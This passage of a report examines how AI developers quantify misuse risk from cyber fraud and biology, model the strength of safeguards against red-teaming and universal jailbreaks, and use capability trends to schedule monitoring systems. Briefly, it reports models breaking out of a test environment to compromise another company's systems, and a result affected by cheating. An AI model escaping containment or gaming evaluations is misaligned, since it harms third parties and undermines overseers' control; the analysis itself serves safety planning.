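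No data directly connect benchmark scores with these probabilities, so the project relies on experts' estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the project's companion paper, notes that the nuclear industry uses expert judgement in a similar way. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. For one ransomware scenario, each expert imagined an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty, then estimated every factor for attackers using it. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. After a discussion led by skilled forecasters, they estimated again.

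With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert made 50 estimates per round. For the other scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts. They could compare the model with the human experts in the ransomware scenario. There, its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

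A simulation then combines the estimates. The computer draws a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of yearly losses. It takes all the values in one draw from the same expert, so a pessimist's estimates stay together. The average can differ from the result of multiplying the best guesses, because experts tend to give the most likely value, not the mean. One formula that the project uses for quantities puts the mean at

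$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6},$$

where *a* and *b* are the limits of the distribution and *m* is the most likely value. With 2%, 3% and 6% from the fraud example, the mean success rate is 3.33% and the expected loss is 25 million euros instead of 22.5 million.

AI systems available in autumn 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. But the two benchmarks behind the estimates test only technical hacking, not deceiving people, so they would be poor evidence for the fraud scenario.

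Murray and colleagues store their scenarios as Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show which uncertain quantities depend on which others. Jackson and colleagues recommend these networks because they can combine expert opinion with data and update every estimate when new evidence arrives. One way to do this is to treat an expert's estimate as if it came from an imaginary set of cases. Suppose the fraud developer gives its 3% estimate the weight of 100 attempts, and investigators then find 20 successes in 400 real attempts that used the model. The combined success rate is

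$$\frac{3 + 20}{100 + 400} = 4.6\%,$$

and the expected loss is 34.5 million euros, which breaks the developer's limit. Had it given its estimate the weight of 1,000 attempts, the rate would be about 3.6% and the loss about 26.8 million, within the limit. The developer should therefore fix the weight before the data arrive, as it does with the threshold.

### From safeguard tests to risk

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use all of a model's abilities, so their estimates describe the risk without working safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written with the UK AI Security Institute, accounts for safeguards. It describes a hypothetical developer that pays red-teamers to get harmful requests past its safeguards and records how long this takes. The aim is to let developers set thresholds on the measured strength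 of safeguards, as the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains.

The yearly risk is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt,$$

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards delay success:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

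Here *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is the number an attacker makes per day, and *E*(*r*) is the time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards. Suppose an attack needs 200 requests at 10 a day, and red-teamers spend 15 days finding ways to get them past the safeguards. An attacker then needs 35 days to reach the same chance of success as in 20 days without safeguards. An attacker who gives up after 30 days never reaches that chance. The developer subtracts the risk without any model from the risk with the protected model to get the uplift in expected harm.

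This version assumes a fixed number of attempts. In the fraud scenario, much of the harm the model adds comes from additional attempts, so the developer would have to set *a* high enough to include them. Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that developers can choose cautious values for all of them. They also warn that too much caution produces false alarms.

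Developers can also use the method to estimate how quickly they must react. In one simulation, somebody discovers a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards for any request. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that can respond within one month has time to act. A one-month response is fast enough for attacks that take months to prepare, but a fraud that takes three days would be over before the developer responded. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open problem.

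### What experts expected in biology

The largest published exercise of this kind concerns epidemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) summarises a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. They estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised their estimates for various test results and safeguards.

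| Condition | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The two safeguards were protection against jailbreaks and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Together they removed about nine tenths of the increase. A developer can't credit all of this reduction to its own safeguards, because only a legislature can pass the screening law.

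Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. After that result, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts a similar question (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Their median estimate of the yearly risk was again 0.3%, not the 1.5% that the earlier participants had given for a world where AI matched the virologists. The participants and the definition of an outbreak differed, so the surveys don't strictly contradict each other. Still, anyone using a conditional estimate should ask again once the condition has come true.

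The later survey accompanied a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks. All three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with language models and 6.6% of those with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant. The median forecast had been that 27% of the group with language models would complete all three. Of the 65 people who answered the survey again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the yearly risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

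These small changes make sense if laboratory skill is only one of several barriers. When participants imagined a future trial in which 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in the laboratory thus roughly doubled the estimated risk. The choice of test matters too. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people using only the internet. A developer that used only this result would have estimated far more uplift than one that used the laboratory trial. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its results don't rule out a larger effect from current ones.

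### Do the numbers give false precision?

A median of 0.3% looks more exact than the opinions behind it. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of participants put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times higher. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates that certain AI abilities would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. But the 90% ranges overlap considerably, at 0.02% to 1.4% without those abilities and 0.15% to 13% with them. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the work gave lower medians, 0.1% and 0.6%. Their rough agreement is only modestly reassuring, because they all supplied numbers for the same model.

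The evidence behind these scenarios and estimates is often thin. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research then available and judged much of it speculative or methodologically limited. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

Readers can tell from a wide range that an estimate is uncertain, but they can't tell from the result that a scenario is missing. Righetti covers lone attackers and very small groups but not states. Murray and colleagues favoured types of attack that had been common in the past, and counted only economic harm. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. A risk model in which every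 attack starts with a human would have given this event a probability of zero.

Defenders of quantification reply that a decision made without numbers depends on the same assumptions as one made with them. A developer that calls the fraud risk "moderate" and releases the model has assumed how many criminals will use it and how often they will succeed. Nobody can check those assumptions unless the developer states them. Murray and colleagues argue that published figures let experts find exactly where they disagree. Suppose one analyst expects 15 attempts per group with a 3% success rate, and another expects 10 attempts with a 4.5% success rate. Both predict losses of 22.5 million euros and would probably use the same word for the risk. But the first analyst has more reason to limit how many messages an account can send, while the second has more reason to make the messages less convincing.

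The reply is a good reason to make the estimates, but not to trust their exact values. They are most useful for comparing options, such as release with and without a safeguard, because many of the errors affect both estimates. They also help developers decide what to test next. An estimated risk slightly below a limit doesn't show that a model is safe. If the plausible range of risk crosses the limit, the developer should treat the model's safety as an open question and report the total with a list of the scenarios it leaves out.

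### Why separate risks are hard to add up

The EU Code of Practice asks developers to judge whether all their risks together are acceptable, which suggests adding them up. One problem is that a sum can count the same criminals' time twice. If the developer modeling invoice fraud also models investment scams, both scenarios may include the same 100 groups, although a group that spends its year on one has less time for the other. Some of the added invoice fraud may also replace other crimes the groups would have committed.

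Different harms also need a common unit before they can be added together. Righetti equates 12,000 additional expected deaths with about 100 billion dollars, or roughly 8 million dollars per death. However, the combined total shouldn't override a separate limit on deaths.

Even when losses are measured in one unit and don't overlap, the chance of a large total loss depends on whether the risks have a common cause. Suppose two scenarios each have a 10% chance of causing a loss of 50 million euros in a year. The expected total loss is 10 million euros whether or not the scenarios are linked. If they are independent, the chance of losing 100 million is 1%. If one jailbreak would set off both, that chance is 10%. Such a link is likely when many products share safeguards, and separate estimates for each scenario won't show it.

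Typical values can't simply be added either. With ten independent scenarios that each have a 10% chance of causing a loss, the median loss in each is zero, and so is the sum of the medians. Yet the chance that at least one of them happens is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

A developer can get a better total by simulating all the scenarios together, including the causes they share, but the total would still cover only those scenarios. Murray and colleagues chose their nine scenarios as representative examples, so even a correct sum would not be the total risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks.

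## Using capability forecasts to plan safeguards and purchases

A test describes the model that exists today. If a developer waits for a test to show that a model needs a safeguard, and the safeguard takes nine months to build, the developer must then hold the model back for nine months or release it without the safeguard. With a forecast of when the need will arise, the developer can start earlier. Deployers, who often pay to work around a model's weaknesses, use forecasts to avoid spending money on weaknesses that the next model won't have.

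### Counting back from a trigger

The simplest forecasts extend a trend. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, so it takes about as long to double from one hour as from ten. A developer can name a level in advance as the trigger by which a safeguard must be ready. Then

$$\text{days to trigger} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2(\text{required increase}).$$

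A fourfold increase takes two doublings, and a tenfold increase takes about 3.3.

Suppose a developer's best model has a time horizon of 12 hours. The developer has decided not to let models with a 48-hour horizon work unattended without a system that monitors their actions. This system takes nine months (274 days) to build. METR (2026) published three doubling times in January, each based on models released since a different year.

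| Models included | Doubling time | Days until the horizon quadruples | Safeguard, if work starts today | Horizon at which work should start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 177 | 97 days late | 5.6 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 262 | 12 days late | 11.2 hours |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 393 | 119 days early | 18.3 hours |

Only the slowest trend leaves enough time. The last column gives an earlier trigger that allows for the lead time. On the fastest trend, the developer should have started when its best model had a horizon of 5.6 hours.

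The safeguard will be ready in time if the horizon takes at least 137 days to double. METR's interval for the middle trend runs from 107 to 161 days, so even a developer who was sure that 2023 was the right starting year would not know whether the safeguard would be late. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later reported doubling times of about four months, which would make the safeguard about a month late.

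Postponing the next training run might help. A six-week delay, like Anthropic's, would more than cover a 12-day gap, but it would cover less than half of a 97-day gap, even if each day of delay pushed the trigger back by a full day.

### How far to trust the trend

The measured growth rate depends partly on which tasks METR uses. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which brings the developer's trigger forward by about 40 days. METR attributes the faster growth to lower estimates for older models and higher ones for recent models. It thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

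In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If the developer's 12-hour estimate contained the same mistake, the true horizon could be as low as 9.6 hours. Reaching the trigger from there would require a fivefold increase, which would take 42 days longer at the middle rate and turn a 12-day delay into a month to spare. The correction should also lengthen the doubling times somewhat, because it lowered recent estimates more than early ones.

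METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, often amounting to a factor of two in either direction, which moves the trigger date by one doubling time. The uncertainty is larger for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR put at 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval as 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 16 months at the middle rate. In a January post for METR (2026), one of the original research's main authors warned that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

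The developer might also fail to notice when a model reaches the trigger. METR's task set has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. These tasks therefore can't show whether a model has reached a 48-hour trigger. The developer could instead set aside several of its own multi-day projects, keep them out of training, and treat the first reliable success as the trigger.

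The newest evidence suggests faster growth. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found that scores on the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). If time horizons accelerated equally, the 88.6-day doubling time would shrink to about 47 days and the trigger would be three months away. This scenario is better used as a stress test than as a forecast, because much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with competitors, as Naam observes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

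Whether the faster pace lasts depends on its cause. METR attributes most of it to AI's help with research and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. AI's help could compound as models improve, but spending can't keep accelerating indefinitely. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

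Waiting a few months to see which trend is right would use up time that the developer probably cannot recover. The fastest and slowest trends take 161 days to differ by a factor of two, which is about the error in a single estimate. By then, the fastest trend would be 16 days from the trigger. The developer may learn the answer sooner by comparing two measurements on the same tasks, because the errors they share partly cancel, but it would still have lost time.

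### Paying for a workaround

Suppose the city's model misreads handwritten letters, so staff type them out first. A contractor offers a tool for 120,000 euros that would save 15,000 euros a month until models can read handwriting well enough to make it unnecessary. The city would lose 30,000 euros on the tool if that takes 6 months and gain 150,000 if it takes 18. (These figures are invented too.)

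Let *q* be the probability of the early date. The expected gain, in thousands of euros, is

$$-30q + 150(1-q) = 150 - 180q.$$

If *q* is 60%, the city can expect to gain 42,000 euros, and the tool remains worthwhile until *q* passes 83%. Rejecting it because better models will probably arrive within six months would be a mistake, since the possible gain is five times the possible loss.

With a perfect forecast, the city would buy the tool only in the late case and gain an average of 60,000 euros. That is 18,000 euros more than it could expect without the forecast, so it should pay at most 18,000 euros for the forecast.

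The city may learn more by asking the contractor when the tool would be ready and its own IT department how long a new model would take to approve and install. If the tool takes three months to build, the city loses three months of savings whether the new model comes out early or late, and the expected gain of 42,000 euros becomes a loss of 3,000. If the tool is ready at once but the city needs more than two months to approve and install a new model, the tool pays for itself even when the model comes out early.

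The contractor might also rent out the tool for 12,000 euros a month, with the right to cancel at any time. The city would then gain 18,000 euros in the early case and 54,000 in the late one, or 32,400 on average if the early case has a 60% probability. That average is 9,600 euros lower than with buying, but the city can no longer lose money. Once the probability of the early date exceeds two thirds, renting is also better on average.

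The city can't take *q* from the time-horizon trend. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A time horizon can mislead even for software. GPT-5's is a little over two hours, but on tasks close to that length the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The city would do better to keep 200 old handwritten letters, test each new model on them and measure how quickly the error rate falls.

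### Which date to plan for

Organisations often plan for a single date, usually the median or the earliest plausible date. The table compares both approaches with planning for the whole range of dates, treating the middle trend as the developer's median.

| Date used | Developer | City |
|---|---|---|
| Median | The trigger comes in 262 days, so the work must go 12 days faster | Better models come in 6 months, so it rejects the tool |
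| Earliest plausible date | The trigger comes in 177 days, so it needs a temporary restriction for up to 97 days | Better models come in 6 months, so it rejects the tool |
| Whole range | It starts now, prepares the restriction and reassesses as new readings arrive | It buys or rents the tool |

The median forecast date is a poor basis for either the developer's plans or the city's. Planning for the earliest date protects the developer but costs the city money, because the city can gain only if the capability arrives late.

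A developer can work out how early to be ready if it can put a price on being wrong in each direction. Let $c_e$ be the cost of each day that the safeguard is ready too early, and $c_l$ the cost of each day that it is late. It should aim for the date by which the probability that the trigger has already arrived is

$$\frac{c_e}{c_e + c_l}.$$

If being ready a day late is as bad as being ready a day early, the developer should aim for the median forecast date of the trigger. If a day late is ten times as bad, the developer should be ready by a date that leaves only a 9% chance of the trigger coming first. This rule also gives "earliest plausible" a definite meaning.

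Acting early does have drawbacks. Engineers lose time for other work, filters turn away legitimate users for months before there is any danger, and the developer may design monitoring for a kind of model that it never releases. Sarma and colleagues describe similar drawbacks for governments, whose premature rules can favour established companies over start-ups, obstruct open-source development and hold back defensive uses of AI. These drawbacks are spread out and delayed, so planners easily give them less weight than a vivid catastrophe. Planners who take the argument that lateness is worse to extremes can justify almost any precaution.

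For dangerous capabilities, Sarma and colleagues still favour assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building testing capacity too soon does much less harm than being caught unprepared. They prioritise investments that are useful whenever advanced AI arrives, such as technical staff and the ability to test models. In the formula, such investments have a $c_e$ close to zero, so there is no reason to delay them.

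### Why forecasts go unused

Researchers have long known that AI forecasts often fail to guide action. Experts surveyed for *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) rated how to make forecasts guide action among the highest priorities for research. Six years later, Sarma and colleagues still find that decision-makers underuse forecasts, partly because they don't show how a decision would change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues add that forecast-based planning rarely develops unless senior officials coordinate it.

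Conditional forecasts address the first problem. Suppose forecasters estimate a 70% chance that the trigger arrives before the safeguard is ready if the next training run stays on schedule, and a 30% chance if the run is delayed by three months. A manager can then judge whether a 40-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth a three-month delay.

Sarma and colleagues also want planners to treat forecasts as scenarios. Defence ministries prepare for plausible, serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. A developer could prepare for the 177-day case in the same way, by deciding now which uses to restrict if the monitoring isn't ready.

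Planners can use triggers to decide when to revise such plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering any assumption of slow progress once AI systems can complete multi-week software projects on their own, or once they substantially automate more than half of AI research. Different decisions need different triggers. Demonstrated capabilities should trigger security measures, even before a model is released, while support for displaced workers can wait for signs of displacement, provided the programmes already exist. Reassessing once a year would be too slow if major capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

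Sarma and colleagues caution against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks designed to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The right response also depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. But if no response is fixed in advance, an impatient manager can always argue that a particular milestone doesn't count. A reasonable compromise is to let a milestone automatically start work that can be stopped with little loss, such as designing the monitoring system, and to require a new decision within a fixed number of days for anything expensive or hard to undo.

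### How recent forecasts fared

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress on tests. AI matched top virologists on a troubleshooting test years earlier than most participants in a Forecasting Research Institute survey had expected. Sarma and colleagues report that AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) both underestimated benchmark progress in an exercise from 2021 to 2023. The superforecasters' predictions were still too low in the second year, although machine learning researchers' predictions improved.

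People who measure AI capabilities have also underestimated them. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR researcher, describes forecasts for 2026 that already looked much too conservative a month later. When the researcher made them, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though the interval was so wide that it is unclear how much of the jump was real. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR found a factor close to two for Anthropic.

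Forecasts of practical results, by contrast, have sometimes been too high. In the laboratory trial, far fewer beginners with language models finished the core tasks than the median forecaster had expected.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, looks more or less accurate depending on which of its predictions one checks. By the end of that year, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his own date for human-level AI from about 2027 to about 2030. Naam compares the task lengths in *AI 2027* with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, models handled tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from METR's benchmark are 33 times the OpenAI figure, and those in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times that figure. But thezvi reads METR's findings on research speed as several months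 ahead of *AI 2027*.

Some of Naam's gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR times skilled professionals who are new to a task, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. *AI 2027* had warned that benchmark times and real ones could differ considerably. Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's real-task horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than projected. This is harder to explain by timing, though researchers may have given the models messier work as they came to trust them.

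A deployer should take this 33-fold gap seriously because, even if the horizon on real tasks doubled every 130.8 days, it would be five doublings, or about 22 months, behind the benchmark horizon. A developer worried about dangerous capabilities can't rely on the same delay, because an attacker may need only a few successes and can choose tasks the model does well.

Trend forecasts can work when the measure means the same thing over time. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Russell and Norvig extended a plot of chess programs' ratings since 1965 and correctly predicted in 1995 that a program would surpass the best human player in 1997. AI forecasters rarely have 30 years of comparable scores. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing power and investment much more robust than predictions of a particular year, which have no track record.

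### What developers do with forecasts

Developers appear to have published little about how they use forecasts to schedule safeguards. The EU Code requires signatories to forecast when they will reach the next capability tier, and Anthropic's filing to investors relied partly on expected progress. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that, in response to METR's findings, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised new safety and security measures and an analysis of the company's pace of progress and where that pace puts it under its Responsible Scaling Policy. This would come closer to using a trend to plan safeguards.

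Outsiders can't yet rely on public risk reports to plan. METR compared Anthropic's August report with internal data and concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A deployer or regulator who calculated lead times from the public report would probably have started preparing too late.

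McCandlish defends the redactions in METR's assessment by arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. This is a fair reason to withhold research methods, but a much weaker one for withholding the lead time for each safeguard, the trigger for starting work and the doubling time the company assumed. Competitors would learn little about training models from this information, and outsiders could use it to check whether the safeguards were likely to be ready in time.

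## Reporting uncertain results to the people who decide

RAND found that decision-makers underuse forecasts, and test results can go to waste in much the same way. A manager may read a report carefully and still misunderstand it, because they don't know the technical meaning of "significant" or because the test measured something other than what the people in the meeting wanted to know. Other reports arrive after the decision, go to people who have already promised a launch date, or lose their caveats as one person after another shortens them.

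### What product and policy staff needed from tests

For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States (eight in research, eight in product work and three in policy) about how they used benchmarks. All compared models by their scores, for example to check whether a new version had become worse. A low score could stop a model, but a high score was rarely enough for a release. One interviewee called a very bad result a "hammer blow" to a project. A software developer said they had never seen anyone launch or hold back a product because of a benchmark.

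Researchers wanted to know whether a new method beat the old one, which a benchmark can show. Product and policy staff wanted to know whether a model was good enough for a particular use, or how dangerous it was. One engineer compared a score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not for comparing two people's health. Several interviewees found the public tests too unlike their customers' requests. Many therefore built their own tests, had people try the model, or checked its output by hand.

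The interviews took place in September 2024 with a small, mostly male group, so they can't show how common these views were. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar gap, arguing that tests still mainly serve developers and product teams, not the people closest to deployment. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) proposes describing the planned use before testing begins, but its example is hypothetical, so it's unclear how well this works under real deadlines.

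Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 technical and policy staff for *Evaluation Cards*. All the policy interviewees said that policymakers need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical details. The team therefore built a website that presents the same results in two ways. Researchers see which test settings are missing, while other readers see a plain-language note that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model.

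Such gaps are very common, and an analyst can't pass on information they never receive. Reuel and colleagues examined about 50,000 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring method, and 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. When a developer and an outsider had both tested a model on the same benchmark, the developers reported none of these settings and the outsiders reported about a sixth of them.

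### Three ways to report one trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of the laboratory trial that had surprised forecasters. The beginners worked without guidance for eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a low-risk virus, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

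The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with either a large reduction or a large increase in success. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

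An analyst could accurately summarise these results in three ways, each of which would probably lead a manager to act differently.

| Summary | What a manager may do | What the manager needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| "No significant difference" | Decide that the models don't help, and postpone safeguards | The trial was too small to detect a doubling reliably |
| "Some uplift" | Decide that the models are dangerous, and restrict them | The interval includes no effect |
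| "Cannot rule out uplift" | Add safeguards as a precaution, or dismiss the phrase as routine caution | How much uplift the trial can't rule out |

"No significant difference" is easy to mistake for "no difference". Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from about 7% to 12%. Suppose a manager starts with even odds that language models have this effect. If the models have no effect, a trial like this finds no significant difference about 95% of the time. After reading that summary, the manager should still put the probability of a doubling at

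$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.64}{0.5 \times 0.64 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 40\%.$$

The actual counts justify a somewhat larger drop, because slightly fewer people finished with language models than without.

The evidence also supports "some uplift." People with language models did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. The pooled analysis gives an 85.5% probability that the effect on a typical task is positive. But a positive effect can be tiny, and a manager who reads only "some uplift" may imagine a much larger one.

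Reporting that a trial "cannot rule out uplift" is of little use unless the analyst adds a size, because no trial can rule out every possible increase. This trial can't rule out that language models make beginners 2.6 times as likely to complete the sequence, which at the internet group's success rate would mean about 17 people in 100 instead of 7. If a developer has set its limit at a doubling, the trial doesn't show whether models exceed it, and a cautious developer would keep its safeguards. If the limit is a fivefold increase, the trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models were below it for beginners like these.

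A developer may also write "cannot rule out" because its tests have become too easy. In a post for METR (2026), one of the researchers who ran the trial notes that models now beat experts on most of the biology benchmarks that companies once used to help rule out risks. A manager who reads the phrase should ask whether testers found a worrying ability or just lacked a test that could rule one out. After OpenAI used the phrase about Astra, further tests confirmed the ability.

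Even the surprise among forecasters is easy to misreport. According to Parry and colleagues, the median forecasts were that 12% would finish with only the internet and 27% with language models too. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded, which is consistent with a rate between about 2% and 13%, so the 27% forecast was clearly too high. But 27% is 2.25 times 12%, and that ratio is inside the trial's interval. The forecasters greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed, but the trial doesn't establish whether they also overestimated the relative benefit of language models.

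### What the trial didn't test

A developer in February 2026 would have wanted to know how much more a dangerous person could do with its newest model. But the trial tested models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 series, on beginners, mostly undergraduates. Hong and colleagues warn that the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

The researchers supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain, and the models had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Both differences probably made success easier. But 40% of the people with language models never uploaded an image for the model to analyse, so more practised users might have got more help. An analyst can't correct for all these differences with a single adjustment, but can tell the manager which ones matter most to the decision.

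Summaries can easily leave out such details. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account by Active Site, the organisation behind the trial, includes the wide interval and the date of the models but omits the 36% figure. It also reports that the language-model group did better at 16 of 17 steps, whereas the paper reports 21 of 22. The two may divide the tasks differently, but a manager who receives both can't tell whether the result has changed.

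### Late results and pressure to launch

Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, according to METR. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its deployment, but the trial took a team of four more than a year. The paper appeared six months after the last laboratory session, so even a manager who read it immediately was reading about older models.

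The researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker benchmarks for each release are still informative. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some leading biology benchmarks, and finding skilled staff was a bigger obstacle than money. The proposal suits hosted models but not models whose weights anyone can download.

Bad results just before a launch put pressure on everyone involved. One of the people Hardy and colleagues interviewed, who developed safety tests for a product, described late nights when results were worse than expected and coworkers tried to slip in a better version before release. He also became nervous when coworkers declared a product ready to launch based on a benchmark. This is one person's account, but the temptation is easy to understand, since disputing a result is easier than delaying a launch. Analysts can better resist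 this pressure if the developer has agreed beforehand when results are due and what happens if they are late. They should also be able to send their findings to whoever approves the release without going through the product team.

### How people read probabilities

An analyst who avoids statistical terms may write "unlikely" or "possible" instead, but readers disagree widely about what these words mean. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. The agencies have an official range for each probability phrase.

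| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best guesses inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 59% |
| Words with a link to a table of definitions | 39% | 64% |
| Words followed by the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people who had the link to the table opened it. A developer that defines "unlikely" in an appendix should therefore expect most readers to use their own definition.

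Professional training doesn't remove the problem. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 19 professional avalanche forecasters gave numbers for "likely" that ranged from 8 to 64 in 100. Different professions can also use the same word differently. When *Words and numbers* compared students' ratings of "probably" on a scale from 0 to 10, the median was 8 for medical students and 7 for journalism students, and a quarter of the journalism students chose 5 or lower. An engineer and an executive may also interpret a word differently without noticing.

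Describing a probability in words instead of numbers can affect a decision even when readers understand the words as intended. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) gave 200 people in the United Kingdom lottery tickets with a prize of 200 pence and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell. Some read that a win was "likely", while others read that it had a 75% chance. Those who took "likely" to mean about 75% asked for about 23 pence less than those who saw the number. The difference between "about as likely as not" and 50% was 14 pence. Only 51 people saw the numbers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

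An analyst can also sway readers through word choice, without changing the estimate. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of helping as one whose benefit was "quite uncertain", although other people had assigned the two phrases the same probability. Describing a result as "some uplift" rather than "no significant difference" may well sway managers in a similar way.

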